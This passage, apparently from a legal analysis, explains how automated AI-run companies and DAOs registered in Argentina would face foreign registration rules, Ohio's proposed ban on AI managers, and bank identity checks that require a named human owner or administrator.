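A company that wants to open a branch abroad usually has to register there. According to Deloitte, Argentina requires a foreign company to prove that it validly exists under its home law, provide a local address and appoint a legal representative. The company can carry out an isolated transaction or appear in court without registering. If other countries apply similar rules, an automated company could make a single purchase abroad fairly easily but would need a representative to open an office. To buy land in England, however, it would have to give Companies House details of its beneficial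 owners or managers.

American states would have more freedom to reject an Argentine company than one from another state, because the constitutional duty to respect other states' laws does not cover the laws of foreign countries. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would also apply to Argentine companies.

Banks are the biggest obstacle. A bank can generally refuse a business it considers too risky, even if the business is legal in its home country. American and European identity checks also require the name of a human owner or manager, which an automated company with no human in charge could not truthfully give. An Argentine DAO could name its human administrator. Even if the final Argentine law lets another company act as the responsible person, a foreign bank would still ask for the name of a human.

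The August changes would therefore make automated companies more useful abroad, although critics demanded the changes for other reasons. A bank that sees "Automated" in a customer's name may still want to know how much the human administrator controls.
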